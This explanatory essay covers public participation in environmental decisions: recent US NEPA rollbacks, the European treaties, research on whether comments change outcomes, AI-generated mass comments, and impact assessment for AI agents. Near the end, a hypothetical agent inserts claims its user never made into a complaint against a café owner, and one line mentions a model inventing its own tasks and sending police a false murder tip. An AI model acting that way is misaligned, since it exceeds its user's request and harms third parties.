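Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023. Agencies now have two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish the shorter assessment, and both have page limits. For the first time, the statute itself also requires agencies to ask for public comment, but only when they issue a notice of intent. The right to comment on a draft came from Council on Environmental Quality regulations, which rested on an executive order that President Carter signed in 1977. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

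The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) withdrew its regulations in spring 2025 and made the change final on 8 January 2026. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions on the withdrawal, some 90,123 of them campaign form letters. CEQ counted roughly 457 unique comments, summarised and answered the arguments, and made no changes. Its position was that it had no power to keep binding regulations once the 1977 executive order had been revoked, however many people objected. The episode is still a fair example of a duty to answer, which an agency can meet without changing its decision.

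In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' decisions. A federal appeals court had blocked a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices held 8–0 that the agency approving the railway did not have to consider the effects of more oil drilling at one end or more refining at the other (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*). Courts must also give agencies "substantial deference" on how far to follow a project's own indirect effects.

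This ruling could hurt Rosa in several ways. The bureau can leave a second mine out of its analysis, even if the new access road would make that mine profitable, because it would be a separate project. The bureau also has more freedom to decide how far downstream to study the groundwater. Even if Rosa wins, the digging may continue, because the Court recognised that a judge need not always set an approval aside while the agency repairs its analysis (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*). According to the Cato Institute's essay *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. Challengers have won in the lower courts, whose review *Seven County* restrains.

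With the central regulations gone, each agency writes its own procedures. The relevant rules for Rosa are the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in force since 24 February. The department moved most of its procedures out of regulation and into a handbook, which it can change more quickly. It must still publish a notice of intent for a full impact statement and invite comments on it, but it no longer has to publish a draft of the statement for comment.

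The department's main reasons are that Congress required comment at only one stage and that further compulsory rounds would make the new deadlines harder to meet. It also argues that the notice of intent is the right moment to gather facts from people who know the land. That is fair for facts like Rosa's low water in August. But a notice of intent contains no finished analysis, so Rosa can't check the bureau's answer to the concerns she raises until that answer is final.

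Interior's bureaus still ask for comments voluntarily. The department lists recent examples, including a timber project in Oregon and the rebuilding of the north entrance road at Yellowstone National Park. A voluntary round of comments can be as informative as a compulsory one, but Rosa has no right to it, and an agency can skip it when a project is unpopular.

Other agencies have made changes similar to Interior's. *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026), from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), finds that most of the new agency procedures follow a CEQ template that limits opportunities to comment, narrows the effects an agency must study and may exclude more projects from review. Guillén reports in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (2026) that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own procedures in June.

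The argument for all this is mostly that reviews take too long. Interior cites CEQ figures showing that an impact statement took an average of 4.1 years between 2010 and 2024. Opponents of the new rule replied that reviews were already getting faster, with the median falling from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024. Interior answered that agencies had also finished far fewer statements, 232 in the later period against 621 in the earlier one, and that 2.4 years was still over the legal limit. Both sides have a point, but neither set of figures separates the time spent on public comment from the rest of the review.

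Congress has now gone further by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which cleared the House by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) announced that evening that the bill was on its way to the president. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) quotes House Democratic leaders as saying that the bill "guts" NEPA and "eliminates judicial review". Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, describes critics' concerns more cautiously, as shorter timelines and narrower access to courts.

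Even when the law requires environmental review is disputed. Waters describes a case argued on 7 October 2026 about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit in Guam requires such a review. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, considers the National Environmental Policy Act dramatically weaker than it was three years ago, and finds it remarkable that reformers still prioritize weakening it further.

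### Europe, and people across a border

European law has changed less, partly because the public's right to take part in decisions rests on a treaty. The Aarhus Convention, signed in 1998, has more than 40 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, but the United States is not among them. Article 1 obliges each party to guarantee access to information, public participation in decisions, and access to justice in environmental matters (FCDO, 2005).

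The Convention also defines who should take part. In the version that the European Union adopted, "the public concerned" covers everyone whom an environmental decision affects or is likely to affect, and anyone else with an interest in it. Environmental organisations count as having an interest if they meet any requirements in national law. The definition covers more than landowners. If the copper mine were in Spain, the public concerned would include a rancher with a well, a tenant in a cottage by the river, and a group that protects the river's otters.

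Article 6 requires the authority to inform these people early in the process about the project, the possible decision, who will make it and how to comment. They must have enough time to prepare and be able to take part while all options are still open. Any member of the public may comment. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons.

Members of the public can complain directly to the Convention's compliance committee. Justice and Environment (2026) has compiled the committee's case law from 2004 to 2025. In an early case about a landfill at Kazokiškės in Lithuania, the committee found in 2008 that ten working days was too short for people to study the documents and prepare comments. It also thought a popular local newspaper was a better place for a notice than a weekly official journal. Both findings concern whether an ordinary resident could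 realistically have taken part, which checking only dates and publications would not show.

Article 9 of the Aarhus Convention lets members of the public concerned challenge both the substance and the procedure of a decision in court if they have a sufficient interest or their rights are at stake. The review must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive". The limit on expense matters because a right to sue is of little use to someone who could lose her house paying the other side's legal fees.

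In the EU, the EIA Directive sets detailed rules for much of this. It dates from 1985, and the current version from 2011, with major amendments in 2014. Some projects always need an assessment, including motorways and open-cast mines larger than 25 hectares. For others, such as smaller mines, national authorities decide whether one is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds. The developer writes a report on the likely effects, and the public concerned must have at least 30 days to comment on it. If the authority approves a project with significant harmful effects, it must make sure that someone monitors them. Rosa's Spanish counterpart now has firmer rights than Rosa does on both public comment and monitoring.

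European courts can uphold an approval despite a procedural mistake. In the *Altrip* case (2013), about a flood basin on the Rhine, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to disregard an error that made no difference to the decision, but barred them from making the challenger prove that the error affected it. This is sensible, since the authority has the files.

If the river below the Spanish mine flowed into Portugal, the mine could harm Portuguese farmers who have no vote in Spain and might not read Spanish notices. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a listed project that could cause significant harm across a border must notify the neighbouring state no later than it informs its own public. It must give people in the affected area a chance to take part equivalent to the one it gives its own residents. It must also consult the neighbouring government, take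 the comments into account and send that government the final decision with reasons.

The neighbouring country still has no power to stop the project, and enforcement depends largely on the treaty's committee and on diplomatic pressure. In 2008, for example, the parties found that Ukraine had broken the Convention over a shipping canal through the Danube delta, next to Romania. However, the Convention does establish that people can have a right to be heard about a project that may harm them, even if they live outside the jurisdiction that approves it.

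### Consultation and consent

In all of these procedures, the authority can consider and answer every comment and still go ahead. *Consent* is different because a refusal stops the project.

The best-known consent standard is free, prior and informed consent, which applies to Indigenous peoples. "Free" means without pressure or bribery. "Prior" means before the authority approves the project, with enough time for the community to decide in its own way. "Informed" means that people understand what will happen and what could go wrong. The community gives or refuses consent collectively, through its own representatives, so a single household can neither block a mine nor approve one.

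Whether states must obtain Indigenous peoples' consent to a project, or only seek it, remains contested. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which is not a treaty, states should consult "in order to obtain" consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands. Governments tend to read this as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, while many Indigenous groups read it as a right to refuse. The Declaration is stricter about relocation, which it rules out without the community's consent. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consultation for ordinary projects on the Saramaka's land and consent for large ones that would have a major impact there.

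US federal law generally offers consultation. An executive order from 2000 requires agencies to consult tribal governments before issuing certain regulations with implications for tribes. When tribes asked the Interior Department to consult them on its new NEPA procedures, the department declined, saying the procedures were internal and did not affect tribal interests in the relevant sense. It read the tribes' written comments along with everyone else's. For a tribe, this is a loss of status, because a comment period treats it as a member of the public rather than as a government.

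There is a good argument against requiring consent everywhere. If a new railway passed ten thousand homes and every household could refuse it, the railway would never get built, or the last household to agree could demand whatever price it liked. The case for consent is strongest where a defined community stands to lose something money cannot replace, such as its land or way of life. Environmental law offers most other people a hearing and a reasoned answer.

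### The working parts

The rules differ between countries, but the basic procedure has five working parts:

- **A triggering decision.** Somebody with authority has to say yes before the project can start, which creates a moment when objections can still matter.
- **An identifiable public.** A mine has a location, so officials can work out who lives downstream, even if they have never heard of Rosa.
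- **Information in time.** People learn about the project and its likely effects while the authority can still change its mind.
- **A duty to answer.** The authority has to give reasons, which makes it harder to ignore a good objection, though it may reject one.
- **A court that can enforce the procedure.** An authority that skips a step risks losing its approval.

The table shows how each part would work for the copper mine.

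| Working part | United States, 1978 regulations | United States, Interior's rules in late 2026 | Aarhus Convention and EIA Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering decision | Federal approval of the mine | Federal approval of the mine | Development consent for the mine |
| Identifiable public | Anyone may comment; standing needed to sue | Anyone may comment; standing needed to sue | "The public concerned", including environmental groups |
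| Information in time | Notice of intent, then a draft statement | Notice of intent; a draft is optional | The developer's report, with at least 30 days to comment |
| Duty to answer | Written response to substantive comments | No general duty to seek and answer comments on a draft | Due account of comments, and a decision with reasons |
| Court | Review for a "hard look" | Review with substantial deference to the agency | Review of substance and procedure, at a cost that is not prohibitive |

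The parts depend on one another. Rosa's right to sue is less useful if she never saw a draft, because she may not have known which errors to point out before the decision. A duty to answer is less useful without a court, since an authority could reply with a form letter. Every part depends on the trigger, because if the company could start digging without asking anyone, there would be no decision for her to comment on.

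## Does public participation change decisions and outcomes?

Supporters of public participation often say that it changes decisions, improves them and makes people readier to accept them. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people sometimes take good evidence for one as proof of all three. Suppose Rosa, the rancher downstream of the proposed copper mine, warns that the planned waste heap would drain towards her well, and the Bureau of Land Management makes the company move it. Her comment has changed the decision but may not have improved it, because the new site could drain towards somebody else's well. Rosa may also still oppose the mine after the change, or she might have put up with the original plan if an official had driven out to explain it.

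### Does the decision change?

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined what agencies changed after people commented, using 108 US environmental impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives under consideration in 78 statements and credited public comments in 69 of those. They also changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 statements and switched to a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104, crediting comments in every case.

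Comments often have a visible effect, and in about one case in five the agency came to prefer a different option. But the explanations come from the agencies, which have a motive to look responsive because a record of changes made after comments is useful if someone sues. Also, not all commenters are like Rosa. PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists other federal agencies, state and tribal governments, and industry among those who typically respond to an agency's first call for comments, so a change that an agency credits to comments may have come from a state wildlife department.

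The results are less encouraging on a different measure. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, compared the draft statement, the public comments and the final statement for 27 water and energy projects in California. They trained software to sort sentences into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if an agency had taken the comments seriously, the final statement should give more of its text to the topics that commenters cared about. The comments emphasized different topics from the drafts, but the share of text on each topic barely changed between draft and final, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

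This measure can miss important changes, because an agency could reverse its finding about Rosa's well in the same number of words. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge this, though they saw no substantial reversals in the documents they read by hand. They also point out that agencies ask for concerns before they write a draft, and that experienced staff can guess many of them. Comparing the draft with the final version would not show influence at that stage.

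The two results are compatible, because Stava and colleagues would count moving a waste heap or adding a monitoring well as a change, but neither would much alter the proportion of a 500-page document that deals with water. Comments seem to change the details of a project fairly often and sometimes the choice between options. There is little sign that they change an agency's view of which issues matter. Neither study measured how often comments stop a project.

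An older review, *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), concluded that impact assessment as a whole, not only the public comments, played a limited role in decisions about design and approval, mainly because it was poorly connected to the process it was supposed to inform. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a later study by Hansen and colleagues, which found that impact statements had little effect on regulators' decisions but that the working groups formed to prepare them did. Affected people may therefore have more influence if they talk to a project's designers during the design process than if they send written comments once the design is finished.

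### Is the result better?

To judge whether public participation leads to better decisions, Beierle and Cayford (2001) used five social goals in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*. They screened more than 1,800 published case studies of public involvement in US environmental decisions and kept 239, ranging from ordinary public hearings to long negotiations. Researchers read each case study and coded more than 100 features, usually as low, medium or high. The table shows how the cases scored on the five goals, excluding cases with weak evidence.

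| Goal | Cases scored | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing public values into the decision | 195 | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 172 | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 165 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Building trust in the agency | 86 | 41% | 14% | 45% |
| Educating participants | 117 | 9% | 15% | 77% |

A decision could score well on quality if, for example, participants had supplied relevant facts, found mistakes or suggested an option that suited more people. Participation would help in this way with Rosa's well, because she knows something about it that the company's engineers do not. The study had no comparison group without participation, so the scores do not mean that participation improved 68% of decisions over what the agency would have done alone.

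In a later and larger study, Kochskämper, Nicolas Jager, Jens Newig and Edward Challies examined the narrower question of whether participation leads to stricter environmental protection. The analysis is included in Kochskämper's *Understanding Learning in Water Governance* (2021). The team found more than 2,000 cases of environmental decision-making in Western democracies, of which 639 had accounts detailed enough to code, and drew a random sample of 305 from those 639. Some of these decisions involved hardly any participation, so the team could compare more participatory processes with less participatory ones.

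Three people read and scored each case separately. They rated the resulting plan or permit from −4, the worst realistic outcome for the environment, to +4, the best, with 0 meaning business as usual. The average was 0.85. They also rated how far participants could shape the decision, how much communication took place, and how well the participants represented the interests at stake.

Power over the decision had the strongest direct link to environmental protection. Each additional point on the five-point scale for power was associated with a plan that scored about 0.4 points higher for the environment, with the other variables in the model held constant. Communication had a smaller, indirect effect by bringing people's positions closer together. Broad representation on its own made little difference to how strict the plan was.

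A strict plan can make a river cleaner only if authorities carry it out. The team coded whether they did, but the case studies often ended too early to tell, so the coders sometimes had to judge what would probably happen. Their model explained only 8% of the variation in implementation. Kochskämper also studied eight participatory planning processes for European rivers in detail. The participants learned a good deal from one another, but this hardly affected how effective the plans were.

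Judging decisions by their environmental results also leaves out people with other priorities. If residents persuade a council to reject a housing estate and protect a meadow, the decision rates well on this measure regardless of what happens to the families who needed homes.

### Do people accept the decision?

The strongest link in the 305-case model was that stakeholders were much more likely to accept a decision when the process had reduced conflict and built trust. Authorities were also somewhat more likely to carry out decisions that stakeholders had accepted. But acceptance by participants may not spread to people who did not take part.

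Beierle and Cayford describe a dispute over deer near Rochester, New York. The state conservation agency chose a task force of 11 people to represent the various interests. The members agreed on a plan for controlling the herd, but this settled the argument only among themselves. Protesters came to the press conference, and opponents obtained a court order that delayed the plan. Someone later left fake pipe bombs on the property of two households that supported it.

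Agreement within the group can also be misleading. Beierle and Cayford looked at 73 cases in which negotiation or a similar process resolved a conflict. In 36% of them, the group reached agreement, or at least reached it more easily, because the organisers had excluded someone, dissenters had walked out, or the group had avoided a difficult issue.

For *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either by a direct vote or through the usual meetings of representatives. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who voted were far more satisfied with the result and more willing to contribute to it. Because the assignment was random, the experiment separates participation's effect on decisions from its effect on acceptance more cleanly than any case study can. A binding vote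 gives people more power than a comment period does, so the effect of consultation could be much smaller. Still, the experiment shows that people may value having a say even when it changes little.

This is encouraging if the process is honest. It also means a company could increase support for its plans by staging a consultation that cannot change them, and surveying participants about their satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

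### What makes participation more influential?

Of the things that might make participation effective, real power over the decision has the best support. In a study of 305 cases, it remained the most stable predictor of strong environmental protection after accounting for what the lead agency wanted. This power can be much weaker than a veto. For example, an agency might promise in advance to adopt whatever a working group agrees within a fixed budget, or let residents choose between three routes for a road.

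Two-way exchange probably helps as well. Beierle and Cayford found that processes in which people sought agreement together did better on all five goals than hearings, workshops and other looser formats, at least for the participants. Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017), in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, compared three European water-planning processes. The process with two-way dialogue, good facilitation and voluntary commitments from participants produced the most effective plan. The 305-case study is less helpful here than it appears, because it combines dialogue and one-way information in a single communication score.

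There are strong reasons to consult people early, but the effect of timing has been measured less directly. By the time a draft appears, an agency may have narrowed ten or more alternatives to two or three, with perhaps one serious contender. Rosa can easily influence where the waste heap goes while it is still only sketched on a map. Once the company has paid for drilling, surveys and engineering drawings, moving the heap costs money and somebody has to admit that the first choice was wrong.

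In 2008 the US National Research Council published a broad review, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern. It drew on case studies, practitioners' experience and research on how groups reach decisions. The review concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when organisers do it well. It listed what this requires, including a clear purpose, a commitment to use the results, enough money and staff, and good timing. The list keeps the conclusion from being circular, because it means "done well" is not defined by whether participation worked.

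All these findings call for caution because agencies decide how much power to share, and they may share more when they already want to protect the environment or when the dispute is easy to settle. Researchers can adjust for an agency's stated goals, but not for everything an official knew about the neighbours when choosing between a hearing and a negotiation. People also choose whether to take part, and those who expect to be ignored may stay away.

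Published cases are also a selective sample, because people write up processes that went unusually well or badly and seldom write up routine ones. Beierle and Cayford found some bias towards successful cases, though they say it did not alter their main conclusions.

Coding case studies adds a subtler problem, because the same author usually describes both the process and its results. An enthusiast may exaggerate both how open the discussions were and how good the plan was, and the coders will then find a link between the two that comes mainly from the author's bias. The 305-case study used three coders, which reduces careless mistakes but doesn't solve this problem, because all three read the same account. These studies can suggest what to try, but they can't predict how much better a particular decision will be.

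### Who takes part?

A housing proposal affects both its neighbours and the people who would move in if it were built. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings about new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), and matched the speakers to voter records. Around 15% of comments supported the proposed housing and 63% opposed it. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and long-standing residents, and nearly three quarters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of voters generally.

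Those speakers were not typical in their views either. In 2010, a clear majority of Massachusetts voters voted to keep a state law that makes it easier to build affordable housing. The comparison isn't exact, because someone can support such a law and object to a particular block of flats without contradicting themselves. But a board that judged its town's opinion by what it heard at meetings would often be wrong.

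Participants in national environmental decisions are often unrepresentative too. They were socially and economically representative of the public in only about a quarter of Beierle and Cayford's cases with usable data, and fewer than half included any effort to consult people outside the group. The negotiations that worked best for participants were also the least representative. They relied on professionals who understood the subject and could commit their organisations, and such people tend to be richer and better educated than the people they speak for.

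Attending a hearing or submitting a comment doesn't guarantee equal attention. Ulibarri and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that businesses comment on regulations more than individual citizens do, and that agencies are more likely to give a substantive reply to an organised group than to an individual resident. A study they cite, by Adam Eckerd, found that over half of the comments on impact statements received only minimal acknowledgement.

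Some barriers are practical. The median draft in the California sample was 475 pages long, excluding references and appendices. Reading one takes days, and assessing the groundwater chapter may require a hydrologist. A farm worker paid by the hour loses wages by attending a weekday hearing, and documents may not be in the language most local people speak.

For Indigenous communities, a standard hearing may also be a poor way to discuss land that families have used for generations. In the 1970s, the Canadian judge Thomas Berger led a more ambitious inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley in the far north. He travelled to 35 communities and heard from almost 1,000 people, many of them in their own languages. Indigenous organisations received public money to prepare their evidence. Berger's report recommended a ten-year delay in the valley so that the government could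 settle Indigenous land claims first, and the government did not approve the pipeline. Canada's energy regulator also rejected the proposed route that summer, so the outcome can't be attributed to the inquiry alone. But the inquiry does show that participation doesn't have to be low in remote or poor communities. The organisers spent three years on it, went to where people lived and paid for expert help.

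### Delay, lawsuits and organised objectors

The first argument against public participation is that it takes time. The old US rules guaranteed 45 days for comments on a draft impact statement, which is only about 3% of the 4.1 years that an average statement took. Public comment takes more time than that, because staff have to read and answer the comments, and they may write longer documents to protect themselves in court.

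Lawsuits add to the delay. Researchers who examined 355 major US transport and energy projects found that 28% of those that needed a full impact statement faced lawsuits before construction, and nearly all of these suits included a claim under NEPA. Opponents took nearly two thirds of the solar projects to court, which casts doubt on the assumption that such suits protect the environment.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. Agencies won about 80% of the cases. Advocacy groups brought most of them, and ten organisations brought about a third of the groups' cases.

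These figures support the serious complaint that a well-funded group can delay a project for years with a case it will probably lose, and that the developer may abandon the project or pay the group to drop the case. People who would have benefited, such as households that would have had cheaper power, rarely have anyone to represent them. The Massachusetts meetings show the same imbalance on a smaller scale.

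*Stakeholders' manipulation of Environmental Impact Assessment* argues that any party, not only objectors, may try to distort an assessment for its own benefit. A developer can pick friendly consultants, describe weak alternatives or publish the documents just before a holiday. A high failure rate in court also doesn't prove that objectors' cases were frivolous, because judges defer to agencies and some weak-looking cases expose real mistakes.

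The right to comment and the right to sue are separate, and a government could keep one while restricting the other, so it also matters which part of the system causes the delay. The litigation figures support quicker courts, shorter deadlines for filing suits or narrower remedies, but they are much less relevant to whether an agency should ask Rosa about her well.

Supporters of participation reply that it can save time. The California Attorney General (2026), objecting to the Environmental Protection Agency's proposed changes, quotes a 2014 federal audit office report, according to which studies and officials credit environmental review with finding problems early, before they become slow and expensive to fix. Clean Air Task Force's *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025) predicts that limiting public engagement will lead to more opposition and delay.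 Both claims are plausible, but neither source quantifies the time saved. The critics have measured how long reviews and lawsuits take, but nobody on either side of this exchange has compared similar projects with more and less consultation, so the net effect of consultation on delay remains a matter of judgement.

### Comments written by AI

Public consultations were receiving bulk comments before chatbots. When the US communications regulator asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student had submitted with automated software.

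Agencies can usually recognise mass letter-writing campaigns because the letters repeat one another. The Council on Environmental Quality could therefore separate out some 90,000 form letters about its withdrawn regulations and answer their arguments together. An AI model can give each letter in a campaign a different wording, tone and supposed author.

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments the government received. People he asked to pick out the machine-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials, who removed the comments. Current models write much better and cost almost nothing to use.

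The same tools can help people who would otherwise say nothing. Fung (2025), in *Publicly Available AI Tools Will Change Public Participation*, gave Google's Gemini an assessment of Liverpool's local plan. Gemini summarised the report fairly accurately and drafted a reasonable letter from a resident about the uneven spread of parks and green space. That is valuable to someone facing a 475-page draft. But the model also added reasons the user had never mentioned, and its letters contained no local knowledge or personal experience, so an official would learn from them only what Gemini could infer from a report the official already had.

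Fung worries more about fake popular movements, in which a company or campaign generates thousands of letters from residents who don't exist or never held the opinions attributed to them. *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment* (Bond and Dusík, 2025) reports a survey of 20 practitioners. Some worried that opponents might use AI to produce statements meant to slow an agency down, while others hoped AI would help more people understand the documents and reply usefully. The sample is far too small to show which effect will be larger.

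The damage bulk comments do depends on what an agency uses comments for. An agency that counts letters for and against a mine is very easy to deceive. Counting letters is a mistake even without bulk comments, because the people who write them are not a fair sample of the public. If the agency looks for new facts and arguments instead, it can treat 90,000 versions of one argument as a single argument, and software can help to group them.

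Invented facts are harder to deal with. A model can write in seconds that a well three miles downstream runs low every August, and the agency may need to send a hydrologist to check. If officials receive hundreds of such claims, they may start to ignore all of them, including Rosa's. Agencies could ask for a location, a photograph or a contact number with any factual claim, and check a random sample. Requiring proof of identity from every commenter would stop more fakes but also deter employees who fear their boss and migrants who fear the authorities.

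Fung recommends keeping human contact at the centre of public participation. A face-to-face meeting is much harder to flood with fake residents, but an agency that relies on meetings will hear mainly from people who are free in the evenings. The agency could avoid both problems by inviting a random selection of residents and paying them for their time.

### What a designer can expect from consultation

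The designers of a consultation can reasonably expect to learn local facts and correct some mistakes if people get the information early and the plan can still change. The people who respond don't need to be a representative group. Rosa's information about her well is useful even if she is the only rancher who writes in, because the bureau can check it.

An open call for comments is a bad way to learn what the public wants. A survey of randomly chosen residents will give a better answer, and the designer of the consultation may also need to seek out affected people who are not organised. Small negotiations with real power have the best record of settling disputes, but people who are not taking part still need a way to see the proposed agreement and object before it becomes final.

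The evidence does not justify promising that consultation will save time, satisfy everyone or protect the people who lose out. After a well-run consultation, most participants may accept a mine that still dries up Rosa's well. She would then need a replacement water supply or the money for one, which consultation alone does not provide.

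## Can people be consulted before an AI agent affects them?

The Bureau of Land Management could consult Rosa about the copper mine because the mine needed its approval and everybody knew where the pit would be. AI agents seldom need a permit, and many don't work in any particular place. Researchers have nonetheless been trying since the late 2010s to adapt environmental impact assessment to software. They began with systems simpler than agents, such as programs that score benefit claims or screen job applicants.

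### From environmental statements to algorithmic ones

An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a study of an automated system's likely effects on people, made before the system goes into use. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, proposed a process for public agencies to carry out these assessments. A city that wanted software to allocate housing, for example, would announce its plans before buying it. The city would assess the likely effects on different communities, let outside researchers examine the system and ask the public for comments. Residents could then challenge an inadequate assessment.

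The purchase triggered this scheme because officials had to decide to spend the money, but a company launching its own product makes the same decision in private.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst considered what would happen if companies had to do the assessments themselves. In his view, the first aim of such a law is to make companies think about harm early enough to prevent it, and the second is to create records that lawmakers can learn from. Because only the company knows its system well, it will always have some discretion over what to examine, and its lawyers and managers will tend to use that discretion to limit liability and protect profits. Selbst therefore expected the first aim to be hard to achieve in the short term. Half-hearted compliance can still serve the second, because regulators can use even mediocre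 records.

*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of where the public fits in. It starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of accountability as a relationship between two parties, in which one has to explain its conduct and the other can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. For AI, these would be the developer and the regulator.

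Metcalf and colleagues think assessment needs the public as a third party, alongside the developer and the regulator. The developer measures its own system and the regulator relies on those measurements, so the regulator's idea of a good assessment shifts towards whatever suits the developer. The public can make demands on the regulator, usually through the courts.

They argue that the developer writes the assessment, chooses what goes into it, and has a reason not to look too hard, because a company that knows about a danger and ignores it may be liable. Even if the developer publishes an honest assessment, a reader who finds a mistake in it needs someone who is obliged to respond, and without standing to sue can only write a letter.

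Suing the company directly is difficult. Metcalf and colleagues describe a case in which Black video makers accused YouTube of restricting their videos unfairly. Their evidence included a former Google researcher's complaint about biased filtering tools. The court said it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools as Google, and YouTube had no duty to publish information that would have settled the question.

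In environmental cases, objectors usually sue the agency that accepted the impact statement. They don't have to prove that the company has already injured them. Metcalf and colleagues want algorithmic assessments to give objectors a similar way to sue.

This persuasively explains why published documents so often change nothing, but the route may be narrower than they hoped. Under *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), which they discuss, a "bare procedural violation" does not give anyone standing in a US federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that more than 6,000 people whose credit files wrongly marked them as possible terrorists lacked standing because the company had not sent those files to anyone. Even if Congress created a right to a proper assessment, a person whom the system had not yet concretely harmed might be unable to enforce it.

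### A form-filing agent goes through the steps

Suppose a company offers an agent that fills in forms on a city's websites. Its users ask it to renew parking permits, request records, apply for grants and report problems. One user, Tom, tells it to do something about the noise from the café downstairs, whose owner, Marta, has never heard of the agent. The agent files a complaint that the café plays music after midnight. The café closes at ten, but the city suspends Marta's licence for outdoor tables until an inspector can visit.

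The first step, *screening*, carries over fairly well. A parking renewal affects hardly anyone except the user, so a rule could exempt it, much as environmental law exempts routine repairs. Forms used to accuse a named person, or to apply for a limited number of grants, would need a closer look. But nobody has to approve the company's launch, so nobody is required to do the screening. The city could do it, since it runs the websites and can decide which forms to accept from agents.

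*Scoping* a mine starts from its location. For an agent limited to a list of forms, the list works almost as well. The company can use it to work out that the agent will affect people named in complaints, rival applicants for grants and the clerks who read the forms. It can't know that Marta will be one of them, but it can find an association of café owners to consult.

The company can also make predictions by running the agent on copies of the forms and counting how often a complaint contains something the user never said. If that happens once in 200 complaints and the agent files 200,000 a year, about 1,000 of them will include something made up. Café owners could argue about that figure, as Rosa could about the forecast for her well. But the company's forecast will go out of date sooner, because the rock under a mine stays the same, while the company may replace the AI model next month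 and users will make requests that no tester thought of.

The duty to compare alternatives may be the most useful part to borrow. The agent could draft the complaint and leave Tom to submit it, or it could quote Tom's words and add nothing. The company could hold complaints for a day so that users can correct them, or leave accusations out of the service altogether. Each option would have reduced the risk to Marta, and people who run cafés might well prefer a different option than the company's engineers would.

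Public comment works only before the launch. Forty-five days is a reasonable time to discuss which forms an agent may file, but the agent can file one about Marta in about a minute. People in a similar position therefore have to speak for her before anyone knows that she will be affected. The 1978 regulations required federal agencies to answer comments, but the company has no such duty. A city could make written answers a condition of using its forms.

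*Monitoring*, the weakest part of the American procedure, could be one of the strongest here. The agent's software can log every filing, and the city knows which complaints its inspectors found to be baseless. Comparing these records could test the prediction of one in 200 within weeks. A form that causes problems could also be withdrawn the same afternoon, whereas an open-pit mine can't be undone. It therefore makes sense to start with one type of form for a few months, publish the results and then consult again.

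If the city formally decides to admit the agent, Marta or her association might be able to challenge that decision in court, depending on local law. But if the company just starts filing forms, a judge has no official decision to review.

Most of this depends on the list of forms. A general agent that can use any website has no such list, and its tasks are unknown until users think of them. The false murder tip in Philadelphia is an extreme example because the model was making up its own tasks, so even Anthropic did not know the police were about to be affected. The only hearing that could have included them was one about whether to run such an exercise on live websites.

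### Three levels at which people could be heard

People could be consulted when a developer releases a model, when a deployer puts an agent to work in one sector, or when an agent is about to take a particular action.

| Level | Who would speak | On what | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's release | Randomly chosen members of the public, consumer groups and organisations that receive many agent requests | General limits, such as whether an agent may pose as a person or submit a form without being asked | The developer, and any authority with power over the release |
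| A deployment in one sector | People in the position of those affected, such as café owners, and the staff who handle the results | Which tasks to allow, what to check, whom to notify and how to correct mistakes | The deployer, and the public body or company whose system the agent uses |
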